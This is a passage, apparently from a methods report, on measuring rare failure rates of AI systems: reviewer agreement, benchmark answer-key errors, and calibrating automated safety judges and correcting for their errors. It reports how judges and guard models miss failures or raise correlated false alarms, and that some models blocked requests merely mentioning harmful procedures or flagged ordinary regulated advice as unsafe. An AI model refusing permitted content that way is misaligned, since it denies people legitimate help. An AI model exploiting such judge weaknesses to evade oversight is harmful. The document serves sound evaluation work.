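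### Agreement on harmful outputs in recent datasets

For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled 1,050 answers from seven open-weight models, marking an answer as harmful if it complied with a malicious request. They agreed on 92.57% of answers, with a kappa of 0.66, but one marked 161 answers as harmful and the other only 103. These figures imply that both marked the same 93 answers as harmful, a positive agreement of about 70%. The harmful share is 8.9% if both people must mark an answer as harmful and 16.3% if one is enough.

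The team's automated judge flagged 15.5% of that sample as harmful, compared with 3.7% of the full collection of 41,944 answers, so positive agreement on the full collection would probably be lower.

Agreement can be much higher when reviewers work out the definitions together. For *Code Red!* (2025), three of the researchers labelled 1,000 model responses to programming requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness. They first discussed the labels, extended the definitions and chose examples. Their pairwise weighted kappas, which count near misses as partial agreement, ranged from 0.91 to 0.95. People who wrote the definitions are likely to agree more than hired reviewers who only read them.

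For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three AI safety experts labelled 50 practice samples and discussed them until they agreed on every ambiguous case. They then reached a kappa of 0.74 on samples whose initial votes had conflicted.

How much reviewers agree depends on which cases they judge. Two datasets of labeled prompts show this, although judging a request differs from judging an answer. For *SalamahBench* (2026), two people judged whether 500 Arabic prompts were harmful. They agreed on 94.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.82 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.88). Kappa was only 0.55 in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), whose dataset deliberately concentrates on borderline prompts that a strong automated filter had misclassified.

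None of these samples resembles the traffic of a system that fails once in a thousand outputs. Their kappas can show whether people understand a standard, but not how many of the flags in ordinary traffic two reviewers would agree on. Measuring that requires two people to label a large sample of the traffic.

### When reviewers agree and are wrong

Reviewers who share a misconception can agree perfectly and still be wrong. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* compares this to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

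Expert labels can also be unreliable. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) examines ratings of classroom teaching on which human experts agreed poorly. One family of models looked better than the humans by standard measures. But when Hardy used methods that allow for unreliable labels, he found that these models relied on spurious correlations and had racial biases.

For tasks with a correct answer, such as mathematics questions, testers usually compare each output with an answer key. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will appear to fail on 3% of them. A system can get a measured failure rate below this floor only by matching some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because it memorised them.

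These mistakes stay on the same questions every time, unlike a reviewer's slips, so running the test again does not average them out. But each question needs to be fixed only once, and the fix improves every later measurement.

### Audits of answer keys

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used an algorithm to find suspicious labels, which crowd workers then reviewed. Researchers later checked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to make a corrected set called MMLU-Redux. They estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained errors, but in virology they found errors in 57% of the questions they analysed.

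In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) asked whether the last few errors on old, nearly solved benchmarks were mistakes by the models or in the answer keys. They gave questions from 15 benchmarks to several models and inspected every question on which at least one model was marked wrong. They then corrected wrong keys, removed badly written questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. On most of the 15, more than half of the apparent model failures came from errors in the benchmark.

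Some of the apparent failures were real. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink, and most of the models tested in early 2025 gave the wrong answer when asked what "it" was. Developers who dismissed all the remaining errors as noise would have missed such cases. Vendrow and colleagues note that the inspection was incomplete, because it could not find a bad question if every model's answer happened to match the answer key.

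Harder benchmarks can have more errors because fewer people can check the answers. Of the 2,500 expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not establish whether the other 689 were valid. The eight models tested scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark. A separate review for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found incorrect or physically impossible reference answers in 16 of 99 physics questions.

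In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of research-level mathematics. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Scores then rose for all models, but *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the rankings stayed similar. The errors had distorted the absolute failure rate much more than the comparison between models.

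### Tests that reject correct code

Coding benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key. A test can reject a correct program if it requires something that the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. Those tasks are at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

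OpenAI recommended a replacement called SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks to be broken, while a panel of software engineers judged 249 to be broken. The two estimates of the share of broken tasks differ by about seven percentage points.

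Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, went further and repaired or removed 480 of the same 731 tasks, or 66%. Their total is higher partly because it includes 223 tasks in which they changed only the grading files. In one faulty task, a program that followed the instructions reported the name "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". Other tests were too lenient. One checked only how the program handled errors, so it accepted a data-storage function that did nothing.

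To check a repair, Dan and colleagues had an engineer who had never seen the original task solve it from the revised instructions. They kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The best system passed 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, which leaves about four failures. A few undetected defects could account for all of them, so even a thorough audit may not support a claim about failure rates below 1%.

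Auditors can also demand stronger evidence than an opinion. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used AI agents to audit 2,265 coding tasks. An agent that suspected a test was too strict had to write a program that followed the task's instructions and show that the test rejected it. The audit found such tests in 1,091 tasks, or 48%. Agents built on two different companies' models both confirmed 963 of these cases and disagreed about the other 128.

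Most audits of this size use disagreement with models to decide which items to inspect, and the share of those items that prove faulty varies widely. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the answer key gave a different one. An automated verifier confirmed that the key was wrong in 23.8% of the cases it checked and found it correct in 65.4%. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, instead flagged items using a statistical model of question difficulty and model ability. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. A tester who fixed only the flagged items would therefore still have a noise floor of up to 3%.

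### Why people miss rare failures

People also miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search for a tool in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

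People may miss rare targets for several reasons. After many pictures without a tool, a person may stop searching sooner or need stronger evidence before answering "yes". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines earlier studies to examine how feedback affects this change in how much evidence people need. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compares searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials and attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention.

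Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport security staff, and drivers looking for road hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to counteract the effect, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts with many targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but this also increased false alarms.

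Nearly all of this research concerns visual search, but a reviewer reading an AI system's answer has to understand the text and apply a standard to it, and may have no single object to find. The closest evidence comes from email. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, had people process 300 messages in a simulated office job, with attacks in 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. However, each person in that group saw only about three attacks, and spotting a malicious email is simpler than judging medical advice. The experiment makes it plausible that reviewers of AI outputs also miss more failures when failures are rare, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

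If the effect were as large as in the luggage experiment, reviewers who caught 93 of 100 failures in a balanced test would catch only 70 of 100 in ordinary traffic. If a failure counted only when two reviewers both flagged it, and they missed cases independently, they would count 49 of the 100. Separately, reviewers may widen their idea of a failure as clear failures become rare, which adds false alarms.

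Testers can measure how often reviewers miss failures by hiding known failures among ordinary outputs. The hidden failures need to be rare, because failures are easier to catch when they make up about half of the set. If they make up 1% of it, each reviewer must read about 10,000 outputs to see 100 of them. Even then, the result applies only to failures similar to the hidden ones, and testers tend to choose clear examples.

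### Estimating error rates without correct labels

When nobody can supply reliably correct labels, statistical methods can estimate reviewers' error rates from their verdicts alone. These methods assume that each output either is or is not a failure, and that reviewers err independently among failures and among non-failures. For example, if one reviewer misses a failure, another is no more likely than usual to miss it.

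Labels from two reviewers on one batch of outputs are not enough to determine how often each reviewer errs. The five unknowns are the true failure rate and each reviewer's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The two-by-two table of the reviewers' labels contains only three independent numbers, because the fourth follows from the total. Many combinations of the unknowns therefore fit the table equally well.

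In the example at the start, suppose that neither reviewer raises false alarms. Each then found 50 real failures, 10 of them shared, so each reviewer finds a fifth of what the other finds. The total would be 50 × 50 / 10 = 250 failures, a true rate of 2.5%. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from the number of animals they catch twice. Now suppose that both reviewers catch every failure. Nearly all the 10 shared flags would be real and the other 80 would be false alarms, giving a true rate of about 0.1%. The same table is consistent with both answers, and the higher one is well above the 0.9% that at least one reviewer flagged.

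Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, solved this problem by adding a second group with a different true rate. Each group supplies three independent numbers, six in all. If the reviewers' error rates are the same in both groups, the second group adds only one unknown, its own true rate, which brings the number of unknowns to six as well.

A tester could use 10,000 outputs from hostile prompts as the second group. Suppose each reviewer flags 500 of them. If the reviewers catch a fifth of failures and never raise false alarms, they should share about 100 flags. If they catch every failure and wrongly flag 0.4% of acceptable outputs, they should share about 460. The tester can therefore use the number of shared flags to judge which explanation fits better, and a number in between suggests intermediate error rates.

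This step fails if reviewers behave differently in the two groups. Failures provoked by hostile prompts may be more blatant than those in ordinary traffic. They are also more common, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that reviewers would catch a larger share of them for that reason alone.

A third reviewer makes it possible to use a single batch. Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of verdicts, which supply seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for this case and for larger panels. It works as follows:

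1. Give each output a provisional probability of being a failure, such as the share of reviewers who flagged it.
2. Treat these probabilities as labels and use them to estimate the overall failure rate and each reviewer's sensitivity and false-alarm rate.
3. Recalculate each output's probability from those estimates, giving more weight to reviewers who appear more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

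The third step uses Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that an output is a failure, given how many reviewers flagged it. Suppose the estimated failure rate is 0.1%, and each of three reviewers catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs. An output with one flag has a 0.1% chance of being a failure. With two flags the chance is about 45%, and with three it is 99.9%. A majority vote would count every output with two flags as a failure, though slightly more than half of them would be acceptable.

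Borderline cases undermine the independence assumption. Suppose that none of 100,000 outputs is a failure, but 500 of them look alarming, such as a correct answer to a poison-control nurse's question about a lethal dose. Each reviewer wrongly flags 60% of these 500 and makes no other mistakes. On average, all three reviewers would flag 108 outputs, exactly two would flag 216, and only one would flag 144. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would produce the same counts if its reviewers caught 60% of failures and never raised a false alarm. The Dawid and Skene method would fit the second case and estimate a failure rate of 0.5% instead of zero.

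The method finds a group of outputs that reviewers tend to flag, but the verdicts alone don't show whether those outputs are failures. As with a majority vote, adding reviewers who make the same mistakes would not help. With four or more reviewers, testers can check whether some pairs agree more often than the model predicts, but the alarming outputs in this example would pass that check.

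## Measuring the error rates of an automated judge

Testers estimate how often an automated judge errs by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which can themselves be wrong. The test has five steps:

1. Fix the written standard, the version of the judge model, its instructions and the score above which it flags an output.
2. Draw outputs at random from the traffic the judge will work on, leaving out any that helped to tune its instructions.
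3. Have people label the outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and adjudicate their disagreements.
4. Run the judge on the same outputs. Estimate its sensitivity from the failures and its false-alarm rate from the acceptable outputs.
5. Calculate a separate interval for each rate.

Suppose the calibration set holds 5,000 acceptable outputs and 200 failures, and the judge flags 20 of the acceptable outputs and 170 of the failures. Its false-alarm rate is 0.4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.24% to 0.62%. Its sensitivity is 85%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 89%. The simplest textbook interval, based on the normal distribution, works badly for rates near zero. If the judge raised no false alarms, that interval would have zero width, as if the false-alarm rate were known to be exactly zero. Exact binomial intervals avoid this problem.

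### Why 95% agreement says little

Developers often report one figure instead, such as 95% agreement with people on a balanced test set. Suppose the set contains 500 failures and 500 acceptable outputs, and the judge gets 50 of the 1,000 wrong. The table shows three judges that fit this description and how each would perform on traffic with a true failure rate of 0.1%.

| Mistakes in the test | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Observed rate | Precision |
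|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 misses | 90% | 0% | 0.09% | 100% |
| 25 misses, 25 false alarms | 95% | 5% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| 50 false alarms | 100% | 10% | 10.1% | 1.0% |

One of these judges gives nearly the right rate, and the other two overstate it at least fiftyfold. Even the nearly correct result is uncertain, because by the rule of three, no false alarms in 500 acceptable outputs shows only that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.6%, six times the true failure rate.

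As with human reviewers, agreement on ordinary traffic is no better guide, because even a judge that never flags anything would score 99.9%.

### How many acceptable outputs the test needs

If a judge raises no false alarms on 3,000 acceptable outputs, its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1%. That is still a weak result for measuring a true failure rate of 0.1%, because about half of the flags could be false alarms. Each false alarm in the test also raises the number of outputs needed for the same bound:

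| 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate | No false alarms | One false alarm | Two false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

People don't have to read all of these outputs to estimate the judge's false positive rate. In a random sample of traffic with very few failures, nearly every output is acceptable, so the sample size is close enough to the number of acceptable outputs, and only the flagged outputs need a human label. If the judge flags 40 of 30,000 outputs, reviewers can read those 40, preferably mixed with some unflagged ones so that they don't know what the judge decided. This shortcut can't estimate sensitivity, because any failures the judge missed are among the unflagged outputs, most of which nobody reads.

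### The shortage of real failures

At a true failure rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 outputs contains about 10 failures. If the judge catches nine of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 55% to almost 100%. Finding 100 failures would take about 100,000 labelled outputs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulates randomly drawn calibration sets of 20 to 200 labels. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a random set of 200 would contain no failures about 82% of the time.

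Testers can collect failures and acceptable outputs separately and decide how many of each to label. Lee and colleagues show that an unequal split can give a shorter confidence interval for the corrected failure rate than an equal one. When failures are rare, nearly all the labels should go to acceptable outputs, because the false-alarm rate affects the number of flagged outputs far more than sensitivity does. For a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs, the best split at a true failure rate of 0.1% is about 330 acceptable outputs for each failure.

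The estimate of the judge's sensitivity still has to be roughly right. If a tester assumes that the judge catches 90% of failures but it actually catches 45%, the estimated failure rate will be half what it should be.

Extra failures can come from user complaints, incident reports and hostile prompts. They need to be chosen without the judge under test, because a collection made only from its own flags would give it a sensitivity of 100%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected answers by four open-weight models to harmful requests and had people label only those that one automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged, because labelling the rest would have cost too much. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) as harmful. That is the judge's precision on this material, but its sensitivity and false-alarm rate remain unknown.

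### Planting failures

Testers can also create failures by inserting an error into an acceptable output. Comparing the judge's verdicts on the two versions shows whether it flagged the altered one because of the error or would have flagged the output anyway.

Ghafouri (2026) used this method in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* to test judges of AI agents that work with simulated patient records. Ghafouri started from 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error such as a wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that judges were not simply flagging any change. Six open-weight models judged every run separately. Ghafouri scored each judge by the share of faulty copies it flagged minus the share of originals it flagged. This is Youden's J measured on matched pairs, so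 a judge that flags everything scores zero.

When the judges saw the full run, their sensitivity ranged from 71% to 96% and their false-alarm rates from 1% to 14%. On average, they caught 99% of wrong units and 98% of wrong patients, but only 49% of the clinical values the agent misreported. MedGemma 27B, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

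The false alarm rate depended heavily on the information the judges received. Judges given only the task and the final answer flagged more than half of the correct runs, and they did no better than chance at telling correct runs from faulty ones. Judges that were also given the agent's actions flagged about 40% of correct runs, and adding what the records system had returned lowered that to about 7%. A calibration result therefore applies only to judges that receive the same information in use as they did during calibration.

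The average sensitivity across all planted errors was 84%, but this figure depends on the mix of errors that Ghafouri chose. If a real agent's failures were mostly misreported values, the same judges would catch only about half of them. Testers should report sensitivity for each type of failure and, if they know how common each type is in real use, weight the average by those frequencies.

Planted failures are usually easier to spot than natural ones because they tend to be clear, isolated errors in otherwise good outputs. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, offers some evidence. It planted 60 errors in rules or formulas, and four judges labelled at most about a third of them as errors. In another part, for all but one of the models tested, each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it saw. The two parts used different procedures, so planting may not explain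 the whole gap. Ghafouri left natural errors to future work. Until someone tests a judge on natural failures, its sensitivity to planted ones is best treated as an optimistic estimate.

People also need to check that a planted failure is a real failure. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, used a language model to plant errors in answers, then reviewed every altered answer by hand. The model sometimes made the wrong kind of change or described an error it had not inserted. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), a length limit had silently cut off one model's texts and created a false effect. Larger samples, replication and two other checks all made the effect look more convincing, and only manual checking showed that it was false.

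Some misses happen even though the judge's explanation describes the error. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that the evaluators of the time missed more than half the planted errors on average, and sometimes described an error in their explanation without lowering the score. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts on runs with misreported values and found that nine of the explanations acknowledged that the value contradicted the patient's record. A stricter instruction to the judge might prevent these misses, though it could also add false alarms.

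### Why precision does not carry over

Precision measured where failures are common may not hold where they are rare, though testers often expect it to. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how wrong this expectation can be for a detector of market reactions to official announcements. They could check its detections against an independent official calendar, although the detector isn't an AI judge.

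They ran it on three sets of dates. On the central bank's meeting dates, every candidate was real, and so were all 126 detections. On the first Friday of each month, 82% of candidates were real, and precision, the share of detections that were real, was 91% (111 of 122). Precision averaged 95.5% across these two sets. On a wider range of business days, only 10.5% of candidates were real, and precision fell to 18.3% (109 of 596).

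A bug had given the detector a false-alarm rate of about 36%. The meeting dates could not reveal it, because they included no candidates that could cause a false alarm. A test set made up almost entirely of failures has the same weakness.

The equation behind the observed rate explains the drop. If p is the true failure rate, then among flagged outputs, on average,

real failures / false alarms = [p / (1 − p)] × [sensitivity / false-alarm rate]

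The first bracket depends on the traffic and the second on the judge. When the true rate falls from 50% to 0.1%, the first bracket shrinks from 1 to about 0.001.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models that check academic citations for fabricated or wrong details. GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the bad citations and wrongly flagged 41.1% of the valid ones. Bad citations made up 54% of the test set, so about 71% of GPT-5.1's flags were correct. If only 2% of citations were bad, which the researchers consider realistic for conference papers, about 4% of its flags would be correct. Among the independent checkers, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have the highest share of correct flags at that rate, about 16%, but it caught fewer than half of the bad citations.

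The table applies the equation to two of these citation checkers and two of the clinical judges. The clinical results are approximate because the published false-alarm rates are rounded to whole percentages.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Precision at 50% failures | At 2% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, citations | 84% | 41% | 67% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, citations | 48% | 5% | 90% | 16% | 0.9% |
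| Gemma 3 27B, clinical | 85% | 3% | 97% | 37% | 3% |
| gpt-oss 20B, clinical | 71% | 1% | 99% | 59% | 7% |

Of the six clinical judges, gpt-oss 20B has the lowest sensitivity but the highest precision in the table. Rankings based on balanced test sets can therefore favor the wrong judge. *Baszta* (2026) describes this problem among classifiers that detect harmful Polish text. A classifier that flags broadly scores well on test sets where 44% or more of the items are harmful. On real user traffic, where a few percent were harmful, one broad classifier had a precision of 11.4%, while a more selective one reached 77.7%.

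Applying a judge's measured error rates to new traffic is safer than applying its measured precision, but error rates can change too. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers published after its training data ended, apparently because it treated unfamiliar citations as fabricated.

### Tests of safety judges

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave several models the same items, about 200 from each of seven safety datasets, split roughly equally between harmful and harmless. The table shows the average error rates of six of the models.

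| Judge | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 25% |

These are small or older models, and the datasets deliberately include difficult items, so stronger judges should do better on ordinary traffic. But the test was too small to show that any judge could measure a failure rate of 0.1%. It had about 700 harmless items, so even a perfect score would only show that the false-alarm rate was below about 0.4%.

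Hu also tested four guard models, which developers train specifically to detect unsafe content. All four raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and many of the items it missed fell outside them.

The consistency of judges also varies with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on answers about violence and other overt harms and on answers giving advice in regulated fields such as finance. The judges were less consistent on the advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of it unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges accepted far more of it. When the team translated the answers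 into five other languages, Haiku's safety verdicts matched 94% of the time for overt harms and 80% for advice. The study had no reference labels, so it could not show which verdicts were right.

A judge can also be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested other judges on a selection of its labelled answers, half harmful and half harmless. When the harmful requests were plainly worded, one judge was right on 45% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, where guessing would give 50%. These scores understate the judge's accuracy in ordinary use, because StrongREJECT had already wrongly labelled every harmless answer in the selection as harmful. The difference between the two models is still a reason not to calibrate a judge on one system and use it on another.

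The wording of the instructions has a large effect on false alarms. Kim and colleagues tried four versions of their instructions on 150 citations, and each model's false-alarm rate varied by 10 to 37 percentage points between versions. The ranking of the models barely changed. More elaborate instructions are not necessarily better. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of instructing automated graders on four datasets, one of them about safety, and found that a single plain rubric worked best. The study measured errors in numerical scores, not false-alarm rates.

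Judges may also fail to apply the standard they are given. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 judges in five languages and found that they mostly kept applying their default definition of safety when given a different one. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), some models blocked requests that merely mentioned a harmful procedure, even under a standard that counted content as unsafe only if it gave usable details of one. Judges can respond to a narrower standard, as MagicSchool's did, but testers need to measure the error rates again each time the standard changes.

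### Acceptable outputs that look like failures

Most false alarms come from outputs that share a topic or vocabulary with real failures but are clearly acceptable when read carefully. In *SARSteer* (2025), people and an automated judge labelled 500 model responses. The judge missed three of 186 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, or 14%. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then discussed the dangerous subject harmlessly, for example by explaining the risk or suggesting a legal alternative.

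Judges differ in how easily such content misleads them. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that one text-based guard model's false-alarm rate on harmless prompts was 65 percentage points higher when the prompts were deliberately difficult than when they were ordinary. For a second model, the difference was 9 points. In a vendor's comparison in *Exstill* (2026), public guard models flagged between 6.8% and 29.2% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

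A judge's overall false-alarm rate is an average over easy and difficult outputs. Suppose 1% of acceptable outputs resemble failures, and the judge flags 30% of these and 0.01% of the rest. In 100,000 acceptable outputs, it raises about 300 false alarms on the outputs that resemble failures and 10 on the others. The overall rate is 0.31%, and about 97% of the false alarms come from the 1% of outputs that resemble failures.

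This judge's measured false-alarm rate would be 0.01% on a calibration set with no look-alikes and 15% on one that is half look-alikes. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends adjusting rates measured on difficult cases to match the harmless traffic in actual use. To do this, a tester can measure the rate separately for look-alikes and other outputs, estimate from a random sample how common look-alikes are, and take the weighted average.

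Making a system safer can change that weighting. If developers train a model to explain its refusals instead of giving a bare "no", it will produce more answers that discuss dangerous subjects harmlessly. If look-alikes rose from 1% to 2% of acceptable outputs, the judge in the example would have a false-alarm rate of 0.61%. The observed failure rate could then nearly double even though the model had become safer.

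### Why similar judges make the same mistakes

Using several judge models may not solve the problem, because models often err on the same outputs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers in which people had already marked the better one. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60.

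A panel of n correlated judges carries roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation. These three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges built from five open-weight models, with a correlation of 0.21, are equivalent to about 3.5.

Correlation matters even more when false alarms are rare. Suppose two judges each wrongly flag 1% of acceptable outputs. If their errors were independent, requiring both to flag an output would cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.56, it would cut the rate only to about 0.56%. Nobody has shown that the correlation stays at 0.56 when errors are this rare, so testers have to measure it on their own outputs.

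Models may share errors because they are trained on similar data in similar ways, but the experiments do not establish the cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between more accurate models and between models with the same developer or architecture. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as those of models from one company. Choosing judges from several companies therefore does not guarantee that their errors will be independent.

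Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. All nine gave the wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings.

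Shared errors also make it risky to use one model's verdicts as reference labels for another. Suppose two models each wrongly flag 1,000 of 100,000 acceptable outputs, and both flag the same 600. A tester who treats the second model's labels as correct will count those 600 false alarms as real failures that the first model caught. The first model's false-alarm rate will then appear to be 0.4% instead of 1%.

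Combining different kinds of judge can help more than adding similar ones. In Ghafouri's clinical test, combining six language models raised Youden's J only from 0.81 for the best single model to about 0.85. A majority vote of the models caught 87% of the planted errors, and a program that checked each run against fixed rules caught 71%. Together they caught 97%, because the program found many of the errors that the models missed. The program raised no false alarms on the original runs, but only because Ghafouri had selected runs that passed it. Measuring its false-alarm rate on new runs would require a separate calibration set.

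## Correcting the observed rate for judge error

A tester who knows how often a judge errs can estimate the true failure rate from the observed rate. There are several statistical methods for this, and all can work well when failures are common. When failures are rarer than the judge's false alarms, some methods need far more human labels than measuring the failure rate without a judge would, and the best methods save very few labels.

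### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The oldest method rearranges the equation behind the observed rate. Grouping the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × true rate

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) proposed a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Applied to a judge, the formula subtracts the false-alarm rate from the observed failure rate, then divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate to account for missed failures. If a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs, an observed rate of 1.089% gives a corrected rate of 0.089% / 0.89, or 0.1%.

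The divisor is Youden's J, so the formula becomes unstable when a judge can barely distinguish failures from acceptable outputs. Fiedler tested two judges on biology answers from the model Gemma 3 12B, where their J was only 0.09 and 0.18, and the resulting intervals for the model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%. Judges of rare failures often have a much higher J, but the subtraction in the formula can still make the estimate unreliable. The true rate is a small difference between two larger numbers, and a small error in either can be larger than that difference.

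The formula does not require the calibration set to contain the same share of failures as the traffic. Lee and colleagues simulated a system with a true accuracy of 50% and varied the accuracy in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout. Testers can therefore add extra failures to the calibration set, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same there as in the traffic. Those rates can differ widely when the calibration outputs come from another system. In Fiedler's test, the judge with a J of 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers had a J of 0.38 on those from Qwen 2.5 7B.

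### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

The formula needs three numbers, and the tester has only estimates of them. Write p for the observed rate, θ for the true rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate. If the judge labels n outputs, and the calibration set has m₀ acceptable outputs and m₁ failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

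Each term in the square brackets is the sampling variance of one estimate, multiplied by the square of that estimate's effect on the result. When failures are rare, (1 − θ)² is almost 1 and θ² is almost 0, so uncertainty about the false-alarm rate counts almost in full, while uncertainty about sensitivity adds very little.

Suppose the judge labels 100,000 outputs, and the calibration set has 1,000 acceptable outputs and 100 failures. At a true rate of 0.1%, the standard error of the corrected rate is 0.36 percentage points, more than three times the true rate. About 99% of the variance comes from estimating the false-alarm rate. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, cut off at zero, would run from 0 to about 0.7%.

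The correction still improves on the raw count, which is wrong by 0.99 points. But a tester who ignored the data and always reported zero would be wrong by only 0.1 points. The corrected estimate can even have a larger average squared error than the raw count, as Greiner showed in a 2003 analysis that Fiedler cites.

### Negative estimates

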